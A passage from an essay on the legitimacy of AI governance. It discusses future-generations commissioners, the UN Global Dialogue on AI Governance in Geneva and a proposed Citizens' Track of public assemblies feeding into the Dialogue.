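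A legislature can also appoint someone to speak for future people. A 2015 law created a Future Generations Commissioner in Wales. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, and must publish their response. Israel's parliament created a similar commissioner in 2001, then let the office lapse after a single term. The lapse left future Israelis without an official advocate, but it shows that living voters' representatives could end the commissioner's influence. A foundation that funds advocates for the future is not accountable to voters in this way.

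### The UN Global Dialogue

Foreigners, unlike future generations, can speak for themselves. The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate. Earlier talks mostly took place in smaller groups such as the G7.

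The co-chairs of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance counted more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). EJIL: Talk! puts the figures higher, at 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions sent beforehand came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other kind of group. This is a real improvement, because business usually dominates technical consultations.

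But Aneja and Gupta also describe the United States as staying outside the Dialogue or at its edge. Foreigners therefore got a hearing in Geneva, but the government with the most power over frontier companies took little or no part. The Dialogue can't enforce anything either.

In a report published by the Global Network Initiative, five civil society coalitions complained that the Dialogue had too few women and Indigenous people, and too little direct exchange between governments and everyone else. They also asked the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas. Co-chair Egriselda López spoke afterwards of deliberately including missing voices next time (Global Network Initiative).

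Advocates who claim to speak for humanity when they call for slowing frontier AI can't assume that people in poorer countries agree. According to EJIL: Talk!, the most promising recurring theme in what governments said in Geneva was universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it. Safety advocates in London and San Francisco tend to say that humanity needs protection from AI, but many of the governments that represent most of humanity were asking for more of it. Those governments could be wrong about the danger, and access and safety are partly compatible. Aneja and Gupta also think the UN too readily assumes that more access is good.

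Governments don't perfectly represent their people either. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, never mentioned human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all did. Many members of the bloc don't hold free elections, so the omission is poor evidence that their citizens don't care about human rights.

Including everyone also makes it harder to agree on anything specific. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of the process. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all would accept it only about 14% of the time. Unsurprisingly, the areas of agreement the co-chairs found are very general. Those listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* include AI's promise for development,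 the need to protect children and the fact that nobody can govern AI alone.

Experts also have a place in the process through a panel of 40 independent scientists, which wrote a report for the Dialogue in three months (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new co-chairs to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the next session. The General Assembly created the panel, so it has better authorisation than most AI experts. But if its report determines what 193 governments discuss, 40 people will have set much of the agenda, so governments should be free to add subjects the panel left out.

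### The Citizens' Track

A coalition of research groups and charities wants to bring ordinary people into the Dialogue as well. It launched the Citizens' Track on AI at a roundtable in Geneva on 7 July, the Dialogue's second day (Connected by Data (2026)). Communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and the results would reach governments through "docking points", the coalition's term for places in the official process where negotiators agree to consider them. Connected by Data's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) adds that the experts' discussions should also help people decide what to do about AI locally.

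The model for consulting people across borders is the Global Citizens' Assembly, which is linked to the UN's climate talks. In 2021 it brought together 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, to write a declaration for the Glasgow summit. Governments heard the declaration but had no obligation to act on it.

In its white paper, the Citizens' Track on AI warns that without public participation AI governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". These are separate problems, because a good publicity campaign might prevent a backlash without giving anybody a say. The Citizens' Track makes a better case when it points out that AI forums have excluded much of the world and given little space to its hopes and fears. Someone in Kampala who joins an assembly can correct people who claim to speak for Ugandans, which is what Saward's and Montanaro's standards require.

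The coalition would still have to show whom its assemblies represent. Which communities hold one will largely depend on the groups that already organise public participation and the funders the coalition is appealing to. In September 2026 the coalition was still designing a toolkit for the assemblies, with workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington (Citizens' Track on AI). If 50 assemblies meet in places chosen because a charity has an office there, their reports could contain plenty of useful evidence without showing what people around the world think.

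The docking points matter even more. Before the next Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, its co-chairs could commit to publishing the assemblies' main recommendations, with a reply from governments to each. Otherwise the woman in Kampala will depend on a facilitator to write down her point, a coalition to pass it on, a co-chair to include it in a summary, and an American official to read that summary, even though the United States may not attend the meeting.
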